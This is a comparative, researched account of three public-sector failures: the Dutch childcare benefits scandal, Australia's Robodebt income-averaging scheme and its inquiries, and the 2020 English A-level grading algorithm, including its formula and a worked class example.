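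The warnings also tended to involve a specific childcare agency. The best known were De Appelbloesem and De Parel, which the ministers knew as fraud cases, so it was easy to see complaints about the debts as defending fraudsters. Parliament also voted down a motion in 2014 for an independent investigation into the high repayments, and another in 2016 to reclaim only the contributions from the De Parel parents.

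Asscher wanted to abolish the allowance and pay childcare providers directly, and his ministry worked on this plan from 2014. By September 2016, about 20,000 parents had childcare debts that they could not pay off in the normal way, and the new system would not have helped them. The government dropped the plan in April 2018. Asscher told the inquiry that he had perhaps been too occupied with solving the whole problem to help the parents already affected.

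Ordinary civil servants knew what the policy was doing to families, but their superiors did not listen, according to Renske Leijten, one of the MPs who campaigned for the parents and later sat on the inquiry committee. In an interview with Dutch News, *Renske Leijten* (2020), she said the worst of it was that everything happened in plain sight.

### Why the courts did not work as an alarm

Dutch judges often agreed with the tax authority, which gave it reason to think its decisions were sound. In Michigan, judges affirmed few of the fraud findings that came before them, but the agency there continued anyway.

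The authority had deliberately brought its strict reading of the law before the courts to get a precedent. In August 2011, in a case about housing benefit, the Council of State held that the law on benefits gave the authority no power to waive or reduce a repayment. The judges applied the same reasoning to childcare benefits. When parents argued that the demands were out of all proportion to their mistakes, the court replied that the law left no room to consider proportionality. It also rejected some parents' argument that the state was taking their property, on the grounds that an advance payment was not yet theirs.

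These rulings also reinforced the practice. On 17 December 2012 Weekers had agreed to let parents in the De Appelbloesem case pay just their missing contributions. Two days later the Council of State upheld full repayment in a similar case. Officials at the authority then advised him that the ruling left no other legal option, and he gave in. At a hearing in 2016, the authority told the court that the law left it no choice.

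Two professors who advised the inquiry disagreed about whether the authority could have broken this circle. Marseille was convinced that the judges would have accepted a milder policy. Zijlstra, who reviewed the case law, thought this possible but unlikely, because the judges had ruled that the law required full repayment. The events of 2019 support Marseille's view, at least on the Childcare Act. In April the court ruled that a shortfall of €115.44 on a bill of €11,891 was too small to justify taking the whole allowance. On 23 October it abandoned the all-or-nothing approach, although parliament had not changed the law in between. The judges presented the change as a new interpretation and pointed to how badly the old one had hurt people. Marseille thought they should instead have admitted that their earlier reading was wrong.

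Many parents also struggled to get their case before a judge. They first had to file an objection with the tax authority itself, which could leave it unanswered for two years. In the Dadim case, the authority had not told parents which documents were missing or wrong, so they hardly knew what to object to.

In 2024 the House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and ignored them. It rejected the possible defence that judges saw only one file at a time and could not know how many families were in trouble. It also found that parliament had made matters worse by limiting people's access to justice, and recommended moving the court out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary. The inquiry's chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of people who received letters demanding €125,000 within a short time and were "denied justice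 even in court", according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*.

### The ruling, the memo and the Ombudsman's report of 2017

González Pérez, the lawyer for the Dadim parents, took their complaint to the National Ombudsman, who referred her to the tax authority's complaints department. The department did not resolve the complaint, so she returned to the Ombudsman in March 2016. He referred her back again and opened an investigation only in November 2016.

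On 8 March 2017 González Pérez won a case at the Council of State. The judges held that the authority had broken the rules when it stopped a Dadim parent's payments partway through 2014, and that it had to assess the months before the stop separately. Two months later the authority responded with another request for documents. According to her, it did not carry out the ruling until December 2019.

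The managers of the benefits department had asked Sandra Palmen, their new coordinator for technical and legal matters, to look into the Dadim case. She sent them her memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the ruling. She wrote that the authority had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate the parents. She also asked how managers could have stopped the benefits of 300 people without a valid reason and then ignored their objections for two years. The managers met the next day, discussed only the procedure for handling the memo, and decided to keep examining the parents one by one. They should have filed the memo with the minutes but did not.

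The memo then took more than three and a half years to become public. In June 2019 officials used it in a briefing for the state secretary, but left it out of the next version. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) relays a report by the broadcaster RTL that junior officials suggested not filing the memo after a meeting in 2019. This would have kept it out of answers to parliament and to freedom of information requests. Their superiors did not object. The government's own auditors received the memo on 9 March 2020 and published a report three days later that did not mention it. The MP Pieter Omtzigt asked for the memo that October, and on 20 October parliament received a copy without the most important passages. The full text followed on 4 December 2020, after somebody had read the missing parts aloud at a public hearing.

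On 9 August 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly, and he recommended apologies and compensation. In September, Wiebes answered a parliamentary question by saying there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called this answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, took office in October and followed his officials' advice to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefits. Parents could apply individually for damages.

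Officials had assured both men that a case like this could not happen again, because in 2016 the authority had given up stopping benefits for whole groups of parents at once. The authority had changed the practice, but the assurance made the Dadim affair look like a single old mistake. Neither man therefore asked how many other groups there had been, and the parents in those groups still had their debts.

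### From one bad case to the cabinet's resignation

MPs asked about the malice label in May 2018 and got general answers. In October Snel offered the Dadim parents €500 for every six months that an objection had been pending beyond two years. During a debate on 21 March 2019 he promised an investigation into the other group cases, but the auditors did not begin it until September.

Snel changed his mind because questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and RTL Nieuws made the authority go back to the Dadim file. On 4 June 2019 he learned that the grounds for suspecting these parents had always been too weak, and that a family could lose several years of allowance over one missing document. A week later he met some of the parents and paused the collection of their childcare debts. MPs asked for the internal documents that summer, and he refused because the cabinet did not release papers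 from internal deliberations.

By August the finance ministry knew of 8,405 parents in the other group cases, 4,527 of whom had outstanding tax or benefit debts. Officials advised Snel against pausing collection for all of them, partly because people might take it as an admission that those cases had gone wrong too. He followed the advice and didn't suspend collection for everybody until MPs insisted on 4 November 2019. The families could therefore face demands for ten more weeks, and the suspension came five months after he had understood what was wrong with the Dadim case.

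The press and parliament deserve much of the credit for the stop, but the 2024 inquiry held MPs and journalists partly responsible for the tough fraud policy, which they had pushed for after incidents such as the Bulgarian fraud.

On 14 November 2019 an advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the authority's treatment of the Dadim parents, which made compensation possible. A decree of 25 December formally replaced the all-or-nothing approach with proportionate allowances, ten years after the State Advocate had recommended something similar. The authority last used the risk model for a monthly selection in November 2019 and switched it off permanently in July 2020.

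The parliamentary committee presented its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The public did not see how the model worked until the government released the documentation on 26 November 2021, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). One day earlier, the data protection authority had decided to impose a fine over the nationality data, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament. Computable put the fine at €2.75 million.

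## Robodebt: from the first legal advice to the stop, 2014 to 2019

Officials first advised in 2014 that raising debts on averaged income alone did not fit the law. The Australian government stopped raising Robodebt debts this way in 2019, five years later. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the chronology, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission changed parts of that account in March 2026.

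Two departments matter throughout. Human Services paid benefits, recovered overpayments and ran the scheme. Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation.

### How a correct report became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The person in the earlier example earned A$26,000 between July and December and truthfully reported no income from January to June. To keep the sums simple, we assume a full benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

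| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is A$5,850. With the 10% penalty that the department could add automatically, the person's bill comes to A$6,435, even though they owe nothing.

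Someone who instead worked from January to June, hid the income and collected the full benefit would owe all A$7,150 of it, but averaging would again produce a debt of A$5,850. The honest and dishonest claimants get the same bill because the calculation ignores when they earned the money.

In practice the department often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had reported, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In the example, there would have been no debt if the employer had reported July to December, but if it had reported the whole tax year, the department would have raised the A$5,850 debt unless the claimant could disprove it. Students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy.

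Averaging can be lawful, and it gives a fair estimate when someone confirms that they earned a steady wage. Officials had occasionally used it that way, usually with the claimant's agreement, but Robodebt dropped the safeguard of having the claimant confirm or agree.

The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 a year, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably already found most of the overpayments. Officials still estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion, according to *Justice for Robodebt*. That averages almost A$1,400 per discrepancy, including those with an innocent explanation.

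### The 2014 advice and the 2015 Cabinet submission

The idea came from the Human Services branch that checked benefit payments, which was under pressure to do more checks. In a June 2014 minute, its staff wrote that the law was no obstacle because one section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. They had misread the section, which allowed it only in specific circumstances. The branch's own figures that year showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those worked out by hand. This was a good reason to stop and investigate, although it does not show how large the differences were.

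Social Services heard about the plan in October. In November David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that the department would not support the "flawed" plan, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers wrote more cautiously that a debt raised under the plan "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services did not pass the legal advice on, but in January 2015 it told Human Services more than once that the plan would need a change in the law.

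Human Services dealt with the objection by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and any mention of new legislation, from a draft brief for the new minister for social services, Scott Morrison. The version Morrison signed on 20 February again mentioned a change in the law, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason for it.

A week later Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the plan, told two Social Services officials that a revised version would not use averaging, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found. This was false. He also removed the reference to averaging from the Cabinet submission, which now promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the plan as one of 51 social services proposals. In the weeks before the budget, its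 members met for four to six hours at a time and worked mainly from finance department summaries.

Four months after the first advice, the objection had vanished from the paperwork, although the method was still the same.

### The pilot results that went no further

The pilot began in April 2015. In May and June officials tried the process on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, a far higher share than in the budget estimates. The department averaged the income of people who did not respond, so the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

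Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but in November Withnell decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether somebody told her the results in person or nobody wanted to give her bad news. The full scheme had already started on 1 July, and staff handled the cases until an online system took over in July 2016.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the cases, told her supervisor and then more senior staff that the process could not find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to Campbell, who did not engage with her concerns, according to the Royal Commission.

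### The outcry of early 2017

By January 2017 the press, welfare groups and academics were attacking the scheme, and much of the argument was about its error rate. Human Services had disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Critics counted the other 20% as errors, while the department denied that the letters contained errors. Both sides missed the larger problem that the 80% included debts calculated by averaging, which might not exist.

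Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made the system easier to use and had staff carry out a manual step before any averaging. From February to August the department also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The department renamed the scheme, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists the renamed scheme as one of four versions. But Tudge kept the averaging and left claimants to disprove their debts. He also used information about individual claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July he knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the scheme, but he still did not order a full review.

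On 6 January, Barry Jackson, the acting head of Human Services, asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department had never obtained such advice. Staff began work on an answer and then stopped. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had told them to stop because she feared the Ombudsman would find out the scheme was unlawful.

Human Services also hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to sort out the scheme's practical problems. By June they had almost finished a critical report, which the department paid for but never took delivery of.

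### How officials misled the Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation that was to include the scheme's legality. Social Services officials who met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January knew about the 2014 advice but did not mention it. Two days later the department asked for new advice from a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. She now wrote that averaging could justify a debt if officials used it as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that a colleague had pressured her, and that she most likely knew the new advice was wrong.

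On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. The department left the 2014 advice out of its reply. But Human Services had separately handed over the minute that Morrison signed, which mentioned a change in the law, and the Ombudsman's office asked about that too. On 1 March Social Services sent the old and new advice and falsely explained that Human Services had adjusted its plan after the 2014 advice.

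The Ombudsman therefore had the first warning five weeks before publishing a largely favourable report. The report gave a lot of weight to a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, wrote that the scheme met the legal requirements. Pratt had not checked whether it did and did not know about the 2014 advice.

The deception is only part of the explanation, because the Ombudsman could have taken independent legal advice or used the office's powers to compel the departments to produce the missing documents. The Royal Commission criticised the office for doing neither. Both departments kept citing the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

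### The tribunal decisions that nobody else could read

On 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman's staff were finishing their draft, Terry Carney decided a claimant's case at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Carney, a law professor, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told Human Services to recalculate the amount from fortnightly salary records and to use its legal powers to get them.

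A Human Services lawyer found no legal error in the decision, so the department did not appeal, but it did not change the scheme either. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants and tribunal members could not learn that the department had lost on this point and accepted the result. Some members continued to uphold averaging, and Human Services took the disagreement as permission to continue.

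An agency that believed in its method would normally appeal against a ruling like Carney's, but the Australian departments seem to have wanted to avoid a precedent. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had gone to court to obtain one. After another defeat in May 2018, Social Services dropped an appeal that a government lawyer had noted would bring the question of legality into the open. One reason given for not appealing was concern for claimants' wellbeing, an explanation the Royal Commission thought one could be cynical about.

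The legal argument still became public on 20 July 2017, when the barrister Peter Hanks set it out at an administrative law conference. A Human Services lawyer emailed summaries to the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, while Hanks was still speaking, and Campbell had an account of it by 8:41 that evening. Neither Musolino nor Campbell sought outside advice. Carney published his own argument in April 2018.

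The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions. If the tribunal had done this in 2017, a welfare lawyer could have found Carney's decision and used it for other clients.

### The outside advice that stayed a draft

Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services in September 2017, read about one of Carney's decisions in March 2018 and asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. Leon later asked her more than once whether the scheme was lawful and, by Leon's account, Musolino assured her that it was.

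Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. She asked to get outside advice, but her superiors refused. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, agreed to it, and on 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that was unfavourable to the scheme.

Essex agreed that the minister should hear about the advice, but no briefing reached him. She said she had told two senior colleagues about the advice. Both denied this, and the Royal Commission believed them. Lumley assembled a folder with every piece of legal advice on the scheme and a chronology, and pressed the matter again in December. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but never asked it to finish the advice. The department's legal unit followed its usual practice of leaving the next step to the officials who had requested the advice, and those officials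 did not act.

In June 2018 Michael Keenan, then the minister for human services, approved travel bans on people with Robodebt debts and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure." His officials had told him that the legal basis was sound. In the tax years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used averaging for between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations.

### The court cases and the stop

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. Human Services recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission saw the government's handling of the case as an attempt to avoid a ruling on income averaging. Such a ruling would have been public, unlike Carney's decisions.

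The Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, was about to publish a second report, with a section on whether the scheme was lawful. On 8 March Leon wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, who sent her the report's final text two days later.

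Human Services took about five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General. In the meantime, another claimant, Deanna Amato, went to court on 6 June. In an opinion received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General found that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

Leon took the opinion to her minister, Stuart Robert, on 29 October. According to his diary, he told her on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. She recalled that she advised him to apologise and admit the error, and that he answered that the government would "double down". The Royal Commission thought he probably said this, but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts.

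On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The terms of reference reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022) record that later that month the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand in Amato's case was invalid. Because the government had stopped defending averaging, the court did not have to settle a contested argument about it. The declaration concerned only Amato's debt, although the government had used the same or a similar approach on hundreds of thousands of other people. The refunds came later, and the scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020.

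### The missing savings and the defences

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but achieved an estimated A$406 million, or 8.5% of that. Running the scheme and winding it up cost A$971 million, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions from people who had received its letters.

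The forecast helps explain why nobody wanted to replace averaging with proper evidence. Collecting wage records for hundreds of thousands of people would have required the staff the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the finance department and others must have understood that only automatic averaging could produce the promised savings.

The officials' main defence was that Human Services had always averaged incomes as a last resort and that claimants had a chance to correct the figures. Some officials sincerely believed this made the scheme lawful. But long use does not make a practice lawful, and if an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, it does not become evidence because that person failed to answer a letter.

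Ministers mostly said they had relied on others. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reported that Morrison said he had followed his departments' advice and that the advice was wrong. Christian Porter, the minister for social services in early 2017, trusted that the Cabinet process had dealt with the legal issues, though he did not know what the submission said about averaging. Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision. Robert said it was his duty to defend government programs, including in interviews where he gave figures for the accuracy of the debts. The Royal Commission accepted that ministers must support Cabinet decisions in public, but not that this excused Robert for citing statistics he knew could not be right.

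Each of these defences has some force on its own, but together they are almost circular. Cabinet relied on the departments, later ministers relied on Cabinet, the Ombudsman relied on a letter from the head of a department, and Keenan then relied on the Ombudsman.

### What Operation Myrtleford changed

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate because it thought an investigation would add nothing of value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). Its watchdog then found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an outside judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation, Operation Myrtleford, began in April 2025 and produced its report on 11 March 2026.

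| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled Social Services colleagues in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
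| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer of Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew that Cabinet was being misled; blocked legal advice and the consultants' report | No corrupt conduct; her deputy probably blocked the report |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Let Cabinet be misled by not asking an obvious question | No corrupt conduct; could rely on his department |

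The Royal Commission had to explain how the scheme came about and why it lasted, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether six people's conduct met a legal definition of corruption. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", so its decision to clear four of the six of corruption doesn't mean that they did their jobs well.

The two inquiries disagree about some facts, most importantly about March 2015. The Royal Commission saw no basis for concluding that Mr McBride, one of the two officials Withnell had misled, knew that the plan still involved averaging when it went to Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that both officials knew by then, and had come to accept the Human Services view that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the older use of averaging as a last resort. If so, Withnell's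 lie mattered less to the outcome than the officials' change of mind. The commission thought that competent independent legal advice before the submission would very probably have prevented the scheme from going ahead without new legislation.

Its version deserves some caution. It heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private, but the additional documents it obtained from the two departments were mostly duplicates of ones already available. Its new evidence was largely testimony, given ten years after the events and partly by people whose own conduct was under investigation. But it questioned the witnesses closely about a narrow set of events, and several confirmed that averaging as a last resort was an old practice.

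The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials told him about such a practice. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new findings demonstrated that his evidence was not untrue. They support him only in part, because the NACC found that the practice existed but said it did not need to decide whether anyone had told him about it before the submission went to Cabinet.

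Nobody faces prosecution from the investigation. The commission could force witnesses to answer, but a criminal court can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. Without the compelled admissions, the commission did not have enough evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson, both already retired, to prosecutors.

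### Not knowing and not acting

| Date | What somebody in the government had | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Advice that averaging did not fit the law | 5 years |
| June 2015 | Pilot results suggesting that most debts would be unreliable | 4 years 5 months |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal decision that averaging could not prove a debt | 2 years 8 months |
| 14 August 2018 | Outside legal advice, in draft | 15 months |
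| 27 March 2019 | The government solicitors' draft advice | Almost 8 months |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's opinion | 8 weeks |

Someone in government knew about the problem the whole time the scheme was running. Other people, including most of the ministers, did not know, largely because officials had not told them or had told them something false. Counting the time they did not know as time spent discovering the fault would be misleading.

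Honest error accounts for some of the delay. During the roughly 23 months from the start of the pilot to Carney's decision, an official could perhaps have believed that averaging was lawful because Human Services had always done it. An honest belief is much harder to accept for the remaining 32 months, at least for officials who knew that the department had lost on exactly this point and that its own lawyer saw no grounds for appeal. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme slightly earlier, at the beginning of 2017, when the unfairness was public and the illegality already probable.

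During the last eight weeks, Human Services held the Solicitor-General's opinion for 35 days before Leon took it to Robert. The Royal Commission attributed this delay partly to a culture that discouraged bad news. Robert ordered the stop ten days after Leon brought him the opinion, but the Royal Commission concluded that he had heard about the government solicitors' draft on 4 July, four months before he gave the order.

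## The exam grading algorithm in England, 2020

On 13 August 2020, schools in England gave out the A-level results produced by the grading algorithm. Four days later, on 17 August, the exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced all the lowered grades with the ones teachers had proposed. By comparison, the Australian government raised debts under Robodebt for four years and seven months. Ofqual itself had given the first warning about five months before the A-level results came out.

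On 18 March 2020, as the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs, taken at 16, and A levels, taken at 18, which largely decide university places. Two days earlier, Ofqual had advised ministers to hold the exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. It listed calculated grades as a last resort and warned that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every pupil would be "challenging, if not impossible". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then announced calculated grades without consulting Ofqual again (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Williamson also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

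### How the algorithm graded a class

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of all the school's pupils taking that subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more. Research suggested that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Except in smaller classes, the algorithm therefore used the rankings and did not use the teachers' grades.

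Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method. For each grade, the algorithm predicted what share of a class would get that grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who reached the grade in recent years, usually three for A levels. *p* is the share of those past pupils who would be expected to reach the grade, based on how pupils with similar GCSE results tend to do at A level nationally. *q* is the expected share for this year's class, calculated the same way. The difference between *q* and *p* raises the prediction if this year's pupils did better in their GCSEs than their predecessors, and lowers it if they did worse. *r* is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, so the adjustment is smaller when many records are missing.

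The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in rank order. Finally, they moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring overall results into line with a national prediction.

Suppose 20 pupils take a subject at a school where nobody has got better than a B in three years. They did slightly better in their GCSEs than earlier classes, which adds 1 percentage point to the expected share of A*s, 2 points to the share with an A or better, and 6 points to the share with a B or better. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 20, so *r* is 0.9. The predicted share of A*s is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9%. In a class of 20, that is 0.18 of a pupil, which rounds to nobody. The share with an A or better also rounds to nobody, while the share with a B or better comes to 25.4%, or five pupils. With similar small adjustments lower down, and no change from the national step, the class gets these grades:

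| Grade | Past pupils (60 over three years) | Teachers' grades | Algorithm's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| U (ungraded) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The teachers expected their best pupil to get an A*. She is ranked first and gets the best grade available, a B. Her own GCSE results make little difference because they count only as part of the class's overall results. The pupil ranked last fails because about one in twenty pupils at this school usually does, although the teachers expected an E. Half the class gets a lower grade than the teachers proposed.

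The pupil in the example would have kept her A* if her class had been very small. Past results are a poor guide when there are only a few of them, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the past entry, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the algorithm combined teachers' grades with the statistics, and above 15 it used only the statistics. A class of three with nine past pupils has a mean of 4.5, and the class of 20 in the example has a mean of 30. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges were below 5, compared with 8% in psychology.

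### What Ofqual and ministers knew before results day

Ofqual tested 11 versions of the algorithm by using earlier results to predict those of 2019. Among schools with at least ten entrants, the version it chose put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual found this somewhat reassuring because examiners who mark the same script also disagree.

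But a university offer can depend on a single grade, and the algorithm was much worse at predicting exact grades. Taylor told MPs that roughly a third of students would probably get one grade higher or lower than they would have earned in the exam. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, put the accuracy at 60%, and another MP said it was below 50% in some subjects. Even these figures assumed that every school had ranked its pupils perfectly.

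Ministers heard about the risks several times. A paper dated 1 May warned them of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades. On 7 August, Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office about the danger to pupils who stood out from their school and to schools that had expected better results. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the Covid inquiry that the education department had known by July that grades would be unfair to pupils whose teaching the pandemic had disrupted, according to a report carried by EdCentral.

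People outside Ofqual also raised concerns. Sir Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, discussed his worries about the algorithm with Ofqual several times. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help but felt that Ofqual's conditions made this impossible. In July the Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model for scrutiny, and doubted that the appeals process would be fair and accessible. About two weeks before results day, the exams organisation Cambridge Assessment identified pupils whose grades looked anomalous.

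None of this changed the plan, partly because nobody had an alternative that met Williamson's instruction. Ofqual said on 21 July that using teachers' grades would raise A-level results by 12% (Tes, *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn*, 2020). The teaching unions also supported the principle of adjusting teachers' grades, and 89% of respondents to a consultation had agreed with Ofqual's aims for it.

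Ofqual also thought appeals would remedy the worst cases. It estimated that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous, which would be some 1,400 A-level grades, mainly those of bright pupils at schools with weak past results. It could spot likely cases, but its lawyers advised that extra rules to correct them would be arbitrary, so it left them to appeals. Anyone else who was unhappy with their grade could sit an exam in the autumn. Taylor said that by July this was no longer a reasonable offer because schools had not reopened and universities had made no arrangements for late entry.

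The 0.2% figure probably made the problem look much smaller than it was, because it covered only pupils whose grades looked clearly out of line. A pupil whose grade dropped from an A to a B through the algorithm's ordinary error did not count as an anomaly but could still lose a university place.

Publishing the method, as the committee had requested, might have helped, but Ofqual withheld the equations and the definition of a small class until results day. It feared that schools, which knew their own rankings, would work out the grades early. The risk was real, but withholding these details prevented teachers from testing the method on their own classes while there was still time to change it.

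### From Scotland's results to England's reversal

Scotland, which has its own exam system, published its results on 4 August. Its exam authority had also adjusted teachers' grades. For Highers, the exams Scottish pupils take for university, the adjustments cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points among the most disadvantaged pupils and 6.9 among the least disadvantaged. A week later, on 11 August, the Scottish education secretary, John Swinney, withdrew all of the roughly 124,000 lowered results and restored the teachers' grades.

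England's own results were still two days away. Ofqual saw the Scottish protest as mainly about disadvantaged pupils, and was confident that its own method did not penalise them. Williamson responded by offering pupils a new way to appeal, using their mock exam results. Ofqual's board met at 8.45 that evening to discuss the idea. At 10.30, while the board was still meeting, the education department announced it to the press, according to Tes' *Revealed* (2020), a timeline based on the board's minutes.

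After the A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August, Ofqual had to decide how the new appeals would work. Few pupils had sat a full set of mock papers under exam conditions. Head teachers had already signed a declaration that the teachers' grades were the most likely ones, so a school that appealed for a higher grade would contradict its own declaration. On Friday, Ofqual's board therefore decided that a successful appeal could raise a grade only as far as the teachers' grade.

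Ofqual agreed this rule with the department and Williamson's office, Taylor said, and published it at about 3 p.m. on Saturday. Williamson phoned that evening to object. The board met again at around 10 p.m., and Ofqual took the page down.

The board dropped the limit at one o'clock on Sunday. By five, Tes reports, Williamson wanted to keep it after all and still preferred not to move to teachers' grades. But the board now seriously doubted that it could run the appeals. Taylor expected the appeals to be slow and to give 85% to 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway. He also expected a few candidates to miss out because they had no mock result. By the end of the day, Ofqual had decided to use teachers' grades for everyone.

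On Monday 17 August, Northern Ireland and then Wales announced the same change, and Ofqual followed at 4 p.m. Pupils could keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher. GCSE results came out three days later on the new basis, so no 16-year-old received a grade that the algorithm had lowered.

### Whose grades the algorithm lowered

Ofqual reported that 39.1% of A-level grades, about 281,000 of 718,276, were lower than teachers had proposed. Of all grades, 35.6% fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, while 2.2% rose.

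National results still looked generous. The share of grades at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 27.6%, mostly because of the small classes. Since private schools tend to have more of these, they gained the most:

| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
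| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual had considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate for the leniency in small ones, but decided against it. The big colleges therefore did worse relative to private schools, though no worse than they had the year before.

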